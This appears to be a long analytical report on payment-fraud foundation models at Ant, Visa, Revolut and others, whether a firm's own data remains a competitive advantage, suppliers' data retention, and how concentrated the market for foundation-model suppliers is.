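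It is also unclear which model produced the result. Han and colleagues credit the 93-million-weight network for payment histories in *TRIDENT-Seq*, but the full model in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*. Both papers report the same loss rates and the same average response time, 46.66 milliseconds. The test is good evidence that Ant's new system reduced losses, but it can't show whether the table and the graph contributed.

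### Fewer labels, and other businesses' histories

Ant tested how many labels pretraining saves by comparing the pretrained history network with the same network trained from scratch. With a quarter of the labels, the pretrained network matched or beat the one trained from scratch on all of them. Recall was 8.3% versus 7.8% at a large online marketplace, and 10.2% versus 8.1% for the smaller merchants. The marketplace difference is well within the variation between training runs, so it is safer to treat it as a tie.

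The gain was far larger at AlipayHK, a digital wallet whose customers had an average of 126 past payments each. After fine-tuning on 76 examples of fraud, the pretrained network reached a recall of 27.8%, compared with 10.4% for the network trained from scratch on all 732 examples. But Ant also used a separate set of labelled payments, with 807 examples of fraud, to choose the training settings. A new business with only 76 known frauds would not have that set, so its results would probably be worse.

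Ant also tested whether one business can learn from another's payments. It pretrained separate copies of the network on equal numbers of histories from the marketplace, the smaller merchants, or both. The table gives recall, in percent, after fine-tuning on some of each business's labels.

| Histories used in pretraining | Marketplace, 10% of labels | Marketplace, 25% of labels | Smaller merchants, 10% of labels | Smaller merchants, 25% of labels |
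|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.79 | 5.68 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Its own | 5.97 | 7.85 | 6.13 | 7.86 |
| The other business's | 5.96 | 8.70 | 8.67 | 6.94 |
| Both | 6.46 | 7.98 | 7.15 | 9.05 |

Pretraining on another business's histories beat no pretraining in all four cases, and in two of them it also beat pretraining on the business's own histories. Customers of the smaller merchants averaged only eight past payments, compared with 30 at the marketplace, so the marketplace's longer histories may have contained patterns that the shorter ones lacked. The exact ranking of the sources is unreliable, because results varied by as much as 2.5 points between fine-tuning runs and Ant pretrained only one network per source.

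Ant also adapted the Antom model to routing, where it raised the share of payments that succeed by 2.16% compared with Ant's existing model. This is weaker evidence than the fraud test because Han and colleagues do not describe how they measured the increase.

### Visa, Revolut and Kuaishou

Three other firms have published results for comparable models. Visa's TREASURE and *TransactionGPT* (2025) both learn by predicting a customer's next payment. The financial app Revolut pretrained PRAGMA on 24 billion events from 26 million users, including payments, trades and taps in the app. The model learns by filling in details hidden during training (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026). *OneLatent* (2026) describes a foundation model that Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, uses to recommend advertisements.

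| Model | Compared with | Result | Tested on live customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREASURE | Visa's deployed system for abnormal payments | 111% better on an in-house measure | No |
| TransactionGPT | Visa's production model for one product | 22% better on an in-house measure | No |
| PRAGMA | Revolut's separate model for each task | 130% better for credit scoring, 2% for lifetime value | No |
| OneLatent | Kuaishou's existing system | Advertising spending 5.2% higher | Yes, for seven days |

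The percentages are not comparable because they come from different measures and comparisons with different older systems. The offline gains are also much larger than the live ones, and a given percentage improvement in ranking past cases does not save the same percentage of money.

The offline gains also reflect two changes made at the same time. The firms replaced older systems with transformers trained on raw histories, and they shared one model across tasks. Yeh and colleagues separated the two by training a transformer only to detect abnormal payments. It was 96% better than Visa's deployed system, so sharing the model across tasks improved the result by only about 8% more. At Revolut, the 100-million-weight version of PRAGMA was 98% better than the old credit model but only 13% better than the same network trained from scratch for credit scoring, which implies that a network without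 pretraining would have been about 75% better than the old model. Pretraining mattered more at Ant. With all the labels, recall for the smaller merchants was 6.9% for XGBoost, 8.1% for the network trained from scratch and 14.3% for the pretrained network.

A firm that trains its own foundation model may still need its older, hand-built features. Without about 400 of them, two early versions of TransactionGPT did roughly 90% worse than Visa's production model. A network that used the features of a single payment, with no history, did 7.7% better than production. In Ant's offline test, by contrast, histories were much more informative than the table of features. One likely reason is that Visa's test used sequences of only eight payments, while Ant's model takes up to 300.

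PRAGMA failed at one task, detecting money laundering, where it scored 47.1% below Revolut's existing model on a measure that combines precision and recall. Money launderers move funds through networks of accounts. The existing model uses features that connect customers, while PRAGMA processes each customer's history separately. Ant's graph of users is meant to capture such connections.

Kuaishou tested its model on local-services advertising from 3 to 10 September 2026, running the new model on 5% of traffic and the existing system on another 5%. Impressions rose by 2.6% and advertising spending by 5.2%. Kuaishou also estimated that revenue rose by 9.6%, but that figure comes from a statistical model, so the spending figure is more reliable. The test was short, but Kuaishou has since moved all production traffic to the new system.

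Reusing a model does not help every part of a platform equally. *SAGA* (2026) describes a model of users' actions across several parts of a service. When engineers added its output to existing recommenders, clicks rose by 5.05% in one place and did not change significantly in another. According to *GenRec* (2026), Netflix starts with a general language model, adapts it to Netflix, and then fine-tunes it for recommendation, so that several applications can share the same base.

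### Why general suppliers do not sell an equivalent

A company that wanted to sell a general model of payments would first need payment records. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a paper on a fraud-detection system, notes that legal and compliance restrictions prevent the release of transaction records, even the 16,140 used in its evaluation. Artificial tables can replace real ones in training general tabular models, but nobody has shown that artificial payments can teach a model how fraudsters behave. Payment records are also specific to the network they come from. TREASURE learns a separate set of numbers for each merchant with enough payments, and these numbers are meaningless outside Visa.

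Other kinds of general models are at best a partial substitute. *TransactionGPT* rejects existing tabular models partly because they handle only small tables, though this is less true of newer models. A stronger reason is that tabular models treat rows as unordered, while a payment history is a sequence. A firm can describe the sequence in extra columns, such as the number of declined payments in the past hour, but someone has to think of those columns.

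Language models can process the sequence as text, but they need much more computing time. Visa's researchers fine-tuned open-weight models to predict the type of shop a customer would visit next. The best of them, with 7 billion weights, was less accurate than a 56-million-weight version of TransactionGPT and took 84.9 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 0.27. Visa processes more than 300 billion transactions a year, or about 9,500 a second. If each processor handled one payment at a time, the language model would need about 800 processors and TransactionGPT about three.

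Ant also allows only 250 milliseconds for the whole decision on a payment. Fetching the customer's history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the model may use up to 120. A language model that needs 85 milliseconds would fit if Ant ran it on its own hardware. Using an outside supplier's model would add network delay and require Ant to send the supplier its customers' payment records.

Time is less of an obstacle for recommendations because a model can prepare them in advance. Kuaishou's foundation model generates a list of candidates after a user's recent activity, and the app picks from that stored list when the user opens a page. An outside supplier has difficulty identifying the user. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) notes that the recommendation models platforms have published assume a logged-in account with a continuous history, which a company working across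 many websites does not have.

Smaller firms can still benefit from these models by buying a service that uses one. For example, a shop that takes payments through Antom, Ant's payment service for merchants, gets the fraud checks as part of the service. Han and colleagues list similar models at the payment company Stripe and at Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts.

### How large must a firm be?

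The computing for one training run is cheap. Revolut trained the smallest version of PRAGMA on 16 processors for about two days and the largest on 32 processors for about two weeks. At the $3 per processor-hour used earlier, these runs cost about $2,300 and $32,000. The best version of TransactionGPT took 480 processor-hours to train, or about $1,400. These amounts exclude failed experiments and the hardware needed to run the finished model.

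Staff cost far more. Ten of the 14 people named on the PRAGMA paper work for Revolut, and ten engineers at $360,000 a year cost $3.6 million. If fraud detection has to pay for the whole team, the yearly payment volume at which the model breaks even is

V* = C / (l × r)

where C is the yearly cost of the team and its computing, l is the share of payment value that the firm loses to fraud with its current system, and r is the fraction of those losses that the new model prevents. Suppose C is $4 million and l is 0.05%. With Ant's reduction of 37.88%, the break-even volume is about $21 billion a year. With 24.07%, the reduction for a firm that already has a good neural network, it is about $33 billion. A retailer with $1 billion in card sales would lose $500,000 to fraud and save at most $190,000, which would not pay for one engineer. Every further task that uses the model lowers the threshold,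 so a bank with lending, payments and marketing can justify the cost at a smaller size than a company that only processes payments.

The amount of data matters too, but a firm may not need billions of records. In Ant's experiments on sharing histories, each pretrained network used about 1.3 million histories and still did better than a network without pretraining. More data would probably help, since both of Visa's models kept improving as the researchers added transactions. The gains from enlarging the TREASURE network levelled off, so a firm with limited data benefits little from a very large network.

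Slope, which lends to small businesses, has only 47 million transactions, too few for pretraining on the scale of Revolut or Visa, according to *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026). Slope instead uses a fine-tuned language model to label each transaction and a pretrained text model to represent the other party's name. It then trains a small network of 2.7 million weights to predict the timing and size of the next payment between two parties. Training took about 30 processor-hours, or $90 at the same price. In an evaluation on real loan applications, the network's predictions allowed Slope to approve 18.2% more applicants at the same loss rate than its previous method, which looked for regular cycles in past payments. Because the network makes only this one kind of prediction, it is closer to a bespoke model built on general components than to PRAGMA.

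## Is a firm's own data still a competitive advantage?

Slope's transaction records improved its lending decisions, and Ant's payment histories reduced its losses to fraud. But such data protect a firm from competitors only if customers value the improvement and rivals cannot match it by other means. Economists had worked out much of the theory before general language models became common.

### When a data feedback loop protects the leader

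In a data feedback loop, people's use of a product yields data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more use. Amazon's recommendations work this way in Iansiti and Lakhani's account. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled an incumbent and an entrant that compete for the same customers period after period. To a customer, each firm's product is worth

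value = s + f(N)

where s is what the product is worth without any learning and N is the number of past periods in which the firm served the market. The function f rises with N until the firm has learned all it can, and then stays flat. A firm that expects to learn a lot from today's customers can sell to them below cost and recover the money later.

In the basic version of the model, the firm that can create more value over all future periods wins. Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can and its product is worth $10 per period. The entrant's product is worth $8 in the first period, $9 in the second, $10 in the third and $11 from then on. If both have the same costs and a dollar next period counts as 90 cents today, the incumbent's product is worth $100 in total and the entrant's about $104. The entrant wins despite starting with less data. If the entrant's product could never be worth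 more than $10 per period, its total would be about $97, and the incumbent would keep the market.

How quickly the gains from more data level off matters as much as how large they are. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of smart thermostats, which learn a household's preferences quickly. A new maker can soon do as well, and Nest, the first producer, now has strong competitors. Driver-assistance systems keep benefiting from more data because they must handle rare situations. A modest amount of driving data might take such a system to 90% accuracy, but going from 99% to 99.99% takes far more and is worth far more to the driver. Data also protect a firm less if they go out of date quickly, or if rivals can see the resulting improvement and copy it. Competitors can easily imitate a better screen layout, but they can't see how a call centre learned to route difficult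 calls to experienced staff.

It also matters which customers benefit from the data. When a thermostat learns one household's habits, that household has a reason to stay, but the data don't help the maker win new customers. Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. In across-user learning, one customer's data improve the product for everyone, as when drivers' phones improve the traffic predictions in Google Maps. Fin, which trains one answering model on conversations from many businesses, also learns across users. A firm that does both has the strongest protection, because its customers would lose their own history by leaving and also want to be where other customers' data will accumulate. Even then, Hagiu and Wright write in *Data-enabled learning* that such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, like those of a telephone network.

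A firm can also break its own data feedback loop by using the data mainly to show more advertising or tailor prices. According to PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, these uses may raise revenue but do not attract more users.

### What Amazon's forecasts gained from more data

The main empirical test from the era of bespoke models is Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*. They used Amazon's own retail sales data to examine how the accuracy of its forecasts changed with the amount of data. They measured that amount in two ways: the number of products, N, and the number of periods for which a product had been on sale, T. Statistical theory suggests that forecast errors shrink in proportion to

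1/√N + 1/√T

so that each additional product or period helps less than the one before. In the data, longer histories made forecasts more accurate, but more products had almost no effect.

The formula suggests why. Suppose a category has 10,000 products and 50 weeks of sales, and both terms carry equal weight. Doubling the history to 100 weeks reduces their sum by 27%, while doubling the number of products reduces it by only 2%, because 1/√N is already small. A company of Amazon's size would therefore see little benefit from more products even if the theory held exactly, though a shop that grows from 50 products to 500 might see more.

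Amazon's enormous product range therefore gave it less of an advantage in forecasting than the popular idea of a data feedback loop implies. Its long sales histories helped, but a competitor that had sold the same products for as long would have histories of similar length. The study does not test recommendations, which rely on using data about one product to sell another.

General forecasting models further reduce the value of long histories, at least for the many series on which the standard methods Jerome and Simon tested never caught up with them. In retail, a firm's own data still gave bespoke models a lead, partly because the data included planned prices and promotions. A retailer's plans for the next eight weeks are useful because outsiders don't have them, and they take up very little storage.

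### Does a general model replace a firm's data or make them more valuable?

Speech recognition went through this change earlier. Users of Nuance's Dragon software once had to train it on their own voices, and it became more accurate the longer they used it. Over the 2010s, developers pretrained systems on existing databases of speech until the software could understand a new speaker with little or no training. Many companies could then offer transcription without years of recordings from individual users. In *Is knowledge power?* Hagiu and Wright predicted that the same would happen in other fields.

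It should happen wherever the patterns in a firm's data are common to many firms. Customers everywhere complain about late parcels in much the same words, so a general model has little to learn from one retailer's emails. A retailer's agreements with its couriers appear nowhere in public, and a general model can't infer them. There, a better general model may raise the value of the firm's data, because it can apply a document that previously sat unused. The two cases can be told apart by measuring

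gain from a firm's data = performance of a model with the data − performance of the same model without them

for a weaker and a stronger general model. If the gain shrinks as the model improves, the two are substitutes, and if it grows, they are complements. Published comparisons seldom allow this. Thomson's lead on legal tests nearly vanished when a newer model came out, but nobody trained that newer model on Thomson Reuters' archive, so the archive might add just as much to it.

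A firm's own data can improve its product without earning it more money. In the model of *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), competing firms build products on the same supplier's foundation model, and each chooses its price and how much of its own data to use for fine-tuning. The data and the general model complement each other, yet firms use less of their data when price competition intensifies, likely because thinner margins mean they earn less from each customer attracted by better quality. The supplier sells both fine-tuning and use of the model, so it can lose revenue from both. More intense price competition lowers the supplier's profits if firms also compete strongly on quality, and raises them otherwise.

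*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) considers a firm that can license its content to an AI platform that also competes with it. Licensing earns the firm money but strengthens its competitor. The platform could instead pay experts to write similar content, and the cost of doing so limits what the firm can charge. Refusing to share protects the firm only if experts are expensive or can't reproduce its content.

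The loop may also benefit the supplier more than the firm. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a firm that uses a model today lowers its cost of adapting models from the same family later. The firm gets more out of its data, but only as long as it stays with that family.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the answer depends on what the data help a model to do. They separate data that help it produce work, such as finished code and signed contracts, from data that help people check work. The second kind includes a lawyer's corrections to a draft, an engineer's reasons for blocking a software release and records of near misses. They expect general models to learn what good output in most fields looks like, which makes the first kind less valuable. The second kind should keep its value because it records what a particular firm rejects,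 and why. In simplified form, their cost of checking one piece of work is

cost of checking = wage × (time needed / skill) / χ

where χ grows with the firm's library of past decisions. If a lawyer on $200 an hour spends 30 minutes on a contract, the check costs $100. A library that doubles χ cuts this to $50.

The distinction is plausible, but their paper is theoretical and probably makes it too sharp. Suppliers already pay experts to reject bad answers as well as to write good ones, so a competitor can buy a record of common mistakes. Only rejections that depend on the firm's own customers, contracts and systems remain private, and those may be a small part of the archive.

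### Which data could a rival buy, copy or generate?

"Proprietary data" covers at least five things, and they differ in how easily a competitor could get an equivalent.

| Kind of data | Could a rival buy it? | Could a rival copy it? | Could a rival generate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical records | Often, unless law or contracts prevent a sale | No, unless they are public | Only by operating for years |
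| Expert-made content | Yes, by hiring experts | Yes, where it is published | Yes |
| Outcomes | Rarely | No | Yes, by serving customers, perhaps at a loss |
| Records of agents at work | Rarely | Partly, from the agent's visible output | Yes, by running agents on real tasks |
| Test sets | Partly, since general ones are on sale | Only if they leak | Yes, with experts' time |

Most managers mean historical records when they talk about their firm's data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) estimates that foundation models use less than 0.01% of the world's data, with most of the rest in proprietary databases, behind logins and in specialised collections. It also reports licensing deals worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Abbott and Marar (2025), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, rely on such markets when they argue that data do not keep competitors out of generative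 AI. Their argument holds for data that firms can buy, such as news articles and shop surveillance footage, of which VAAK, a Tokyo start-up that detects shoplifting, acquired 100,000 hours. But legal restrictions keep payment histories off the market, and most firms cannot afford to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for data.

A large archive can also lack the data that a new product needs. The start-up x.ai built an assistant that arranged meetings by email. When its founder, Dennis Mortensen, was asked whether Google's huge stores of emails and calendars were a threat, he replied, "They actually have no data set, as in zero." Google had many emails between people, but none in which a person responded to a software agent. The only way to get these was to run an agent and record the replies.

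Outcomes are harder to obtain than records because they exist only after someone has acted. The firm that handled a customer's problem knows whether it was solved, and a payment company learns of a fraud weeks later from the chargeback. An entrant can collect outcomes by charging a low price for its service, as the entrant in Hagiu and Wright's model does. How long this takes depends on how rare the important outcomes are. An entrant would soon see thousands of solved delivery queries, but it might wait years for enough examples of an unusual fraud.

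Records of agents at work are the newest kind of firm data and the most disputed. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) claims that businesses run by AI agents gain "compounding intelligence", because every interaction improves the system and a competitor would need equivalent data to catch up. This is the same data feedback loop as in recommendations, and the same conditions apply. If an agent learns most of what it needs from its first 10,000 tasks, the ten-millionth adds little. The claim also assumes that the firm trains on the records or feeds them back to the agent in some other way.

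Competitors may also be able to copy what an agent has learned, by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes the largest alleged case. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted reasoning in agents. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train its Kimi K3 model. The paper concludes that the lasting value of interaction data depends on how costly extraction is, and that the evidence is too recent to settle the question.

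A firm that offers a public chatbot faces a smaller version of this threat. A rival could pose as a customer and train its own model on the chatbot's answers, but it would not learn which answers solved real customers' problems. Distillation therefore lets a rival copy a model's behaviour more easily than it can obtain the firm's data on outcomes.

Test sets let a firm find out quickly whether a new model is better for its work, as Hebbia did. But they do little to keep competitors out, because they cost comparatively little and a competitor with good staff can write its own.

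### The rarity argument

Strategy scholars are more sceptical. Their standard test holds that a resource gives a firm a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, competitors lack it, and they can't imitate it. *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, by David Wingate, Barclay Burns and Jay Barney in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, applies this test to AI. They accept that AI is valuable, but argue that every company will have it, so it will benefit whole markets without favouring any one firm.

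They treat proprietary data as the strongest objection, but give several reasons why it protects firms less and less. Most models learn from much the same data. Synthetic data is improving, and researchers are working on models that need fewer examples. General models are already competent at many things, so a firm needs only a small amount of its own data to adapt one, and rivals can easily collect that much too.

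Ant's experiments support part of this reasoning, since pretraining greatly reduced the number of labelled frauds it needed. But the pretraining used millions of payment histories, which a rival could not easily collect. A firm can manage with little data only when someone has already pretrained a model on the right kind of records. Suppliers have done this for text, and increasingly for ordinary tables, and any firm can use their models. For payments, the advantage has moved from labelled examples to unlabelled histories.

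Wingate, Burns and Barney illustrate their view with start-ups that offer cheap AI therapists. These start-ups all build on similar models, so their products will perform about equally well. Fine-tuning on the best transcripts of real therapy may put one ahead for a while, but in the long run the winner will be a company with better access to patients, perhaps through partnerships or referrals. Access to customers is a complementary asset, which is something a firm needs in addition to a technology in order to profit from that technology. On this view, the transcripts matter less than the relationships through which a company obtained them.

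In an article for the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, Barney and Martin Reeves argue that generative AI is more likely to remove an advantage than to create one, but that it can increase the value of an advantage competitors cannot reproduce with AI. Data that only one firm can collect would qualify. In *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026) propose that the rare resource is how widely and how well a firm's employees use the tools. They leave their propositions for others to test.

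A project can use unique data and still fail the other parts of the test. Morgan Stanley fine-tuned a tool on its own decades-old code to translate languages such as Cobol into plain English. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026), the bank estimates that the tool saved its developers 280,000 hours while reviewing more than 9 million lines of code. No outsider has that code, but other old banks can do the same with their own Cobol, so the savings are useful but don't necessarily put Morgan Stanley ahead.

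### Do suppliers learn from their customers' data?

All of this assumes that a firm's data stay with the firm. If a supplier trained its general model on requests from many customers, across-user learning would still occur, but the supplier would own the result, and each retailer's data would improve the model its competitors rent. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that dominant technology firms draw their power more from control over data flows across several markets than from any single dataset. IFOW, a British research institute that studies work, extends the concern to know-how in *Economic Sovereignty and the Question of Post-Deployment Training* (2026). Records of employees using AI reveal how a firm makes decisions as well as what it has decided.

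The dispute became public in June 2026, when Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days, saying it needed the data to check for misuse. One adviser to companies told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that they had an "almost allergic reaction". In July Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, warned companies that when they buy intelligence, they give up knowledge as well as money. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir gave a similar warning. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* that by September some large customers, including Nvidia and Palantir, had restricted which models their staff could use.

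Many of these warnings come from companies that sell AI products, including Microsoft and Palantir. The claim in PYMNTS that every query sends business data to an outside lab appears beside a description of Oumi, a start-up that helps firms build specialised models. None of these reports documents a case in which a supplier trained on a business customer's data against its terms.

The suppliers' statements cover three practices that the public argument often runs together:

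| Practice | What the suppliers state |
|---|---|
| Training on customers' content | OpenAI and Anthropic do not do this by default under enterprise contracts |
| Keeping content | Anthropic keeps chats with Fable and Mythos for 30 days; OpenAI offers enterprise customers zero retention |
| Collecting metadata (information about use, not the content itself) | Both do. OpenAI uses it to understand how customers use its services; Anthropic aggregates and anonymises it and does not train on it |

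OpenAI saw a chance to win customers, and on 19 August it repeated its offer of zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that stores some data but lets customers hold it themselves. A firm can therefore avoid retention by choosing a different supplier or model. But the firm can't easily check what happens to metadata, and Forlini reports that many security experts think suppliers could learn from customers' behaviour without training on their content. For example, a supplier might see that law firms send thousands of long contracts every evening and build a product for reviewing them, without using any confidential text.

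The risk depends on the kind of data. Records, expert-written examples and the steps of an agent's work pass through the supplier's computers whenever a firm includes them in a request. Outcomes usually stay in the firm's own systems, unless it sends them as feedback or uses them to fine-tune a model through the supplier's interface. A firm can easily overlook that running a private test on a rented model reveals the questions, even if it keeps the answers to itself. Testing an open-weight model on the firm's own hardware does not reveal them to the supplier.

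## Will a few companies control the supply of foundation models?

The number of good suppliers affects what a firm pays and whether it can leave a supplier it distrusts. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, economists began to argue about how many suppliers would survive. Most expected few, though for different reasons, and the evidence from late 2026 fits some of those reasons better than others.

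### What it costs to supply a model

A supplier of foundation models has three kinds of cost, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). It pays a large fixed cost to pretrain the model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each use, and a running cost that rises with every request. Suppliers have economies of scale because the average cost of a request falls as they spread the fixed costs over more requests. They also have economies of scope because one pretrained model serves many uses.

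Most of the fixed cost goes on computing power, data and people. The research organisation Epoch estimates that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and spending on computing for leading models has roughly tripled every year. Data have become harder to get because many publishers now block the programs that collect text for training. One study found that 79% of US news sites blocked OpenAI's program. Google and Meta, however, can train on material from their own platforms, such as YouTube and Facebook. Engineers who have trained very large models are scarce and prefer employers with plenty of computing power, so a newcomer usually has to pay more to hire them.

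A short calculation shows how fixed costs limit the number of suppliers. If equal suppliers share a market, the largest number that can cover their costs is

n = m × R / F

where R is the yearly revenue of the whole market, m is the share of revenue left after running costs, and F is what each supplier must spend a year to keep its model among the best. Suppose the market is worth $100 billion, half of it is left after running costs, and F is $10 billion. The table shows what happens if revenue then doubles every year while the fixed cost triples.

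| Year | Market revenue | Left after running costs | Fixed cost per supplier | Suppliers the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | 5 |
| 2 | $200 billion | $100 billion | $30 billion | 3 |
| 3 | $400 billion | $200 billion | $90 billion | 2 |
| 4 | $800 billion | $400 billion | $270 billion | 1 |

If revenue tripled as well, the market could support five suppliers every year. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether investment needs or expected profits will grow faster. Price competition can also reduce the number of suppliers. If suppliers cut prices by 20% in the first year and sold no more than before, revenue would fall to $80 billion while running costs stayed at $50 billion. The remaining $30 billion would support only three suppliers.

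Running costs are low compared with pretraining but not compared with prices. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, before the company sold shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is 55% of revenue, although the expense covers more than answering customers' requests. Before the filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after the cost of serving customers, close to the half assumed in the table.

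The filing also gives an idea of what it takes to stay among the leaders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand.

### What economists predicted

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several. When they revised the paper 14 months later, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4, and they described competition as fierce. In a public ranking where users choose the better of two answers, the top model would have won only 57.7% of comparisons with the fourth. Pricing seemed close to Bertrand competition, in which suppliers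 of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers running costs.

Korinek and Vipra still worry that the market could tip to one supplier, as the markets for several digital platforms did after years of losses. Economies of scale and customers' reluctance to change supplier both push in that direction. Network effects are weaker than they were for the platforms, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. But a model supplier, unlike a social network, can use its current product to build the next one faster. If this effect is strong enough, the leader's advantage grows with every generation.

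Their other worry is vertical integration, in which one company supplies several stages of production. A company that sells models and also sells chips, cloud computing or office software could cut rivals off from computing power or customers. But integration can also lower prices, because customers pay one profit margin instead of two.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that an inventor cannot keep exclusive control of a foundation model's design for long. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and much AI research is probably too abstract to patent. Secrecy about weights, data and training methods works better, but engineers who change employers take their knowledge with them.

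Azoulay and colleagues argue that the leading companies are protected by their control of six complementary assets: computing infrastructure, the capacity to run models for many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and data from users. They expect the owners of these assets to dominate, while newcomers build applications on the leaders' models much as developers do in smartphone app stores. Their historical example is synthetic insulin, where Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk remain dominant although patents on the formulations expired more than two decades ago. They see the best hope for open competition in a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken its rivals. When they wrote, Meta was the obvious candidate because it released its Llama models openly.

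Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, expect market concentration to depend on who uses a model. A general model that anyone can use has strongly increasing returns, because it benefits from the data feedback loop and its extra revenue pays for exclusive data that smaller rivals can't afford. These gains shrink as the number of users grows. A model built for one industry gains little from users elsewhere, so Schrepel and Pentland expect more of these to survive, with perhaps one dominant model for each use. They expect the strongest competition among models tuned to a single person or company. They advise governments to put "innovation first" by restricting suppliers only to address documented risks and by publishing, before adopting a new rule, an assessment of whether it would lead to monopoly.

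*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) gives the most optimistic account. It was written by four researchers, three of whom work at Charles River Associates, an economic consultancy. It argues that the conditions that made search and social networks tip toward a dominant firm are mostly absent. A chatbot's users don't attract more users, and suppliers find it hard to turn conversations into automatic improvements. Each answer also costs enough that suppliers have to charge for it, so entrants can compete by charging less, which they couldn't do against a free service.

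Asoni and colleagues also surveyed organisations in May 2025. Of the 281 that answered a question about which models they used, 80.4% used more than one and 38.4% used at least four. But the respondents were probably more interested in AI than most managers, because the invitations went to the mailing list of a Harvard institute that studies digital business and only 0.5% of recipients took part. The consultants have advised Microsoft on investigations into its partnership with OpenAI, and Farronato, who teaches at Harvard, joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the research.

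### How concentrated is business use?

Three sources measure suppliers' shares of business use in different ways. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, asked 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large companies which models they used in production. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a16z, another investor in AI companies, covers 100 chief information officers at very large companies. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* adds the shares those officers expected for 2026. The newest figures are in Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which counts payments by US businesses that use Ramp, a provider of corporate cards. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that this sample covers more than 85,000 businesses.

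| Source | Period | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | Share of use in production | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| a16z | Late 2025 | Share of spending on models | 56% | – | – |
| eMarketer, from a16z | Expected for 2026 | Share of spending on models | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| Kharazian | October 2026 | Share of businesses paying the supplier | 40.6% | 44.8% | – |

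Competition authorities often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

HHI = Σ (share in %)²

Menlo's figures, which also give Meta's Llama 9% and DeepSeek 1%, produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,131. The shares expected in the a16z survey produce at least 3,457. Both are above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market under the 2023 US merger guidelines. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated. At these minimum values, that is between four and five on Menlo's figures and about three on a16z's.

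The market looks more open than it did at the end of 2023. By the estimate Korinek and Vipra use, products built on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, then took 69% of spending on generative AI, which made the market about as concentrated as one with two equal suppliers. Menlo found that OpenAI's share had halved from 50% in less than two years. This weakens the idea that user data would lock in the early leader, since ChatGPT had far more users than its rivals for most of that time.

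The newest figures suggest a market with two leading suppliers and a small but fast-growing third. In October 2026, 6.3% of businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Google is probably stronger than payment data suggest, because a firm that uses Gemini inside Google's office software may not pay for it separately. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* also leaves out Google's revenue, because Google is not a start-up.

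Ramp's figures also support Asoni and colleagues' claim about customers with several suppliers, and they come from a much better sample. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for some AI product. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, paid both. A firm that already uses two suppliers can easily move work between them, but the market stays concentrated if most firms choose the same two.

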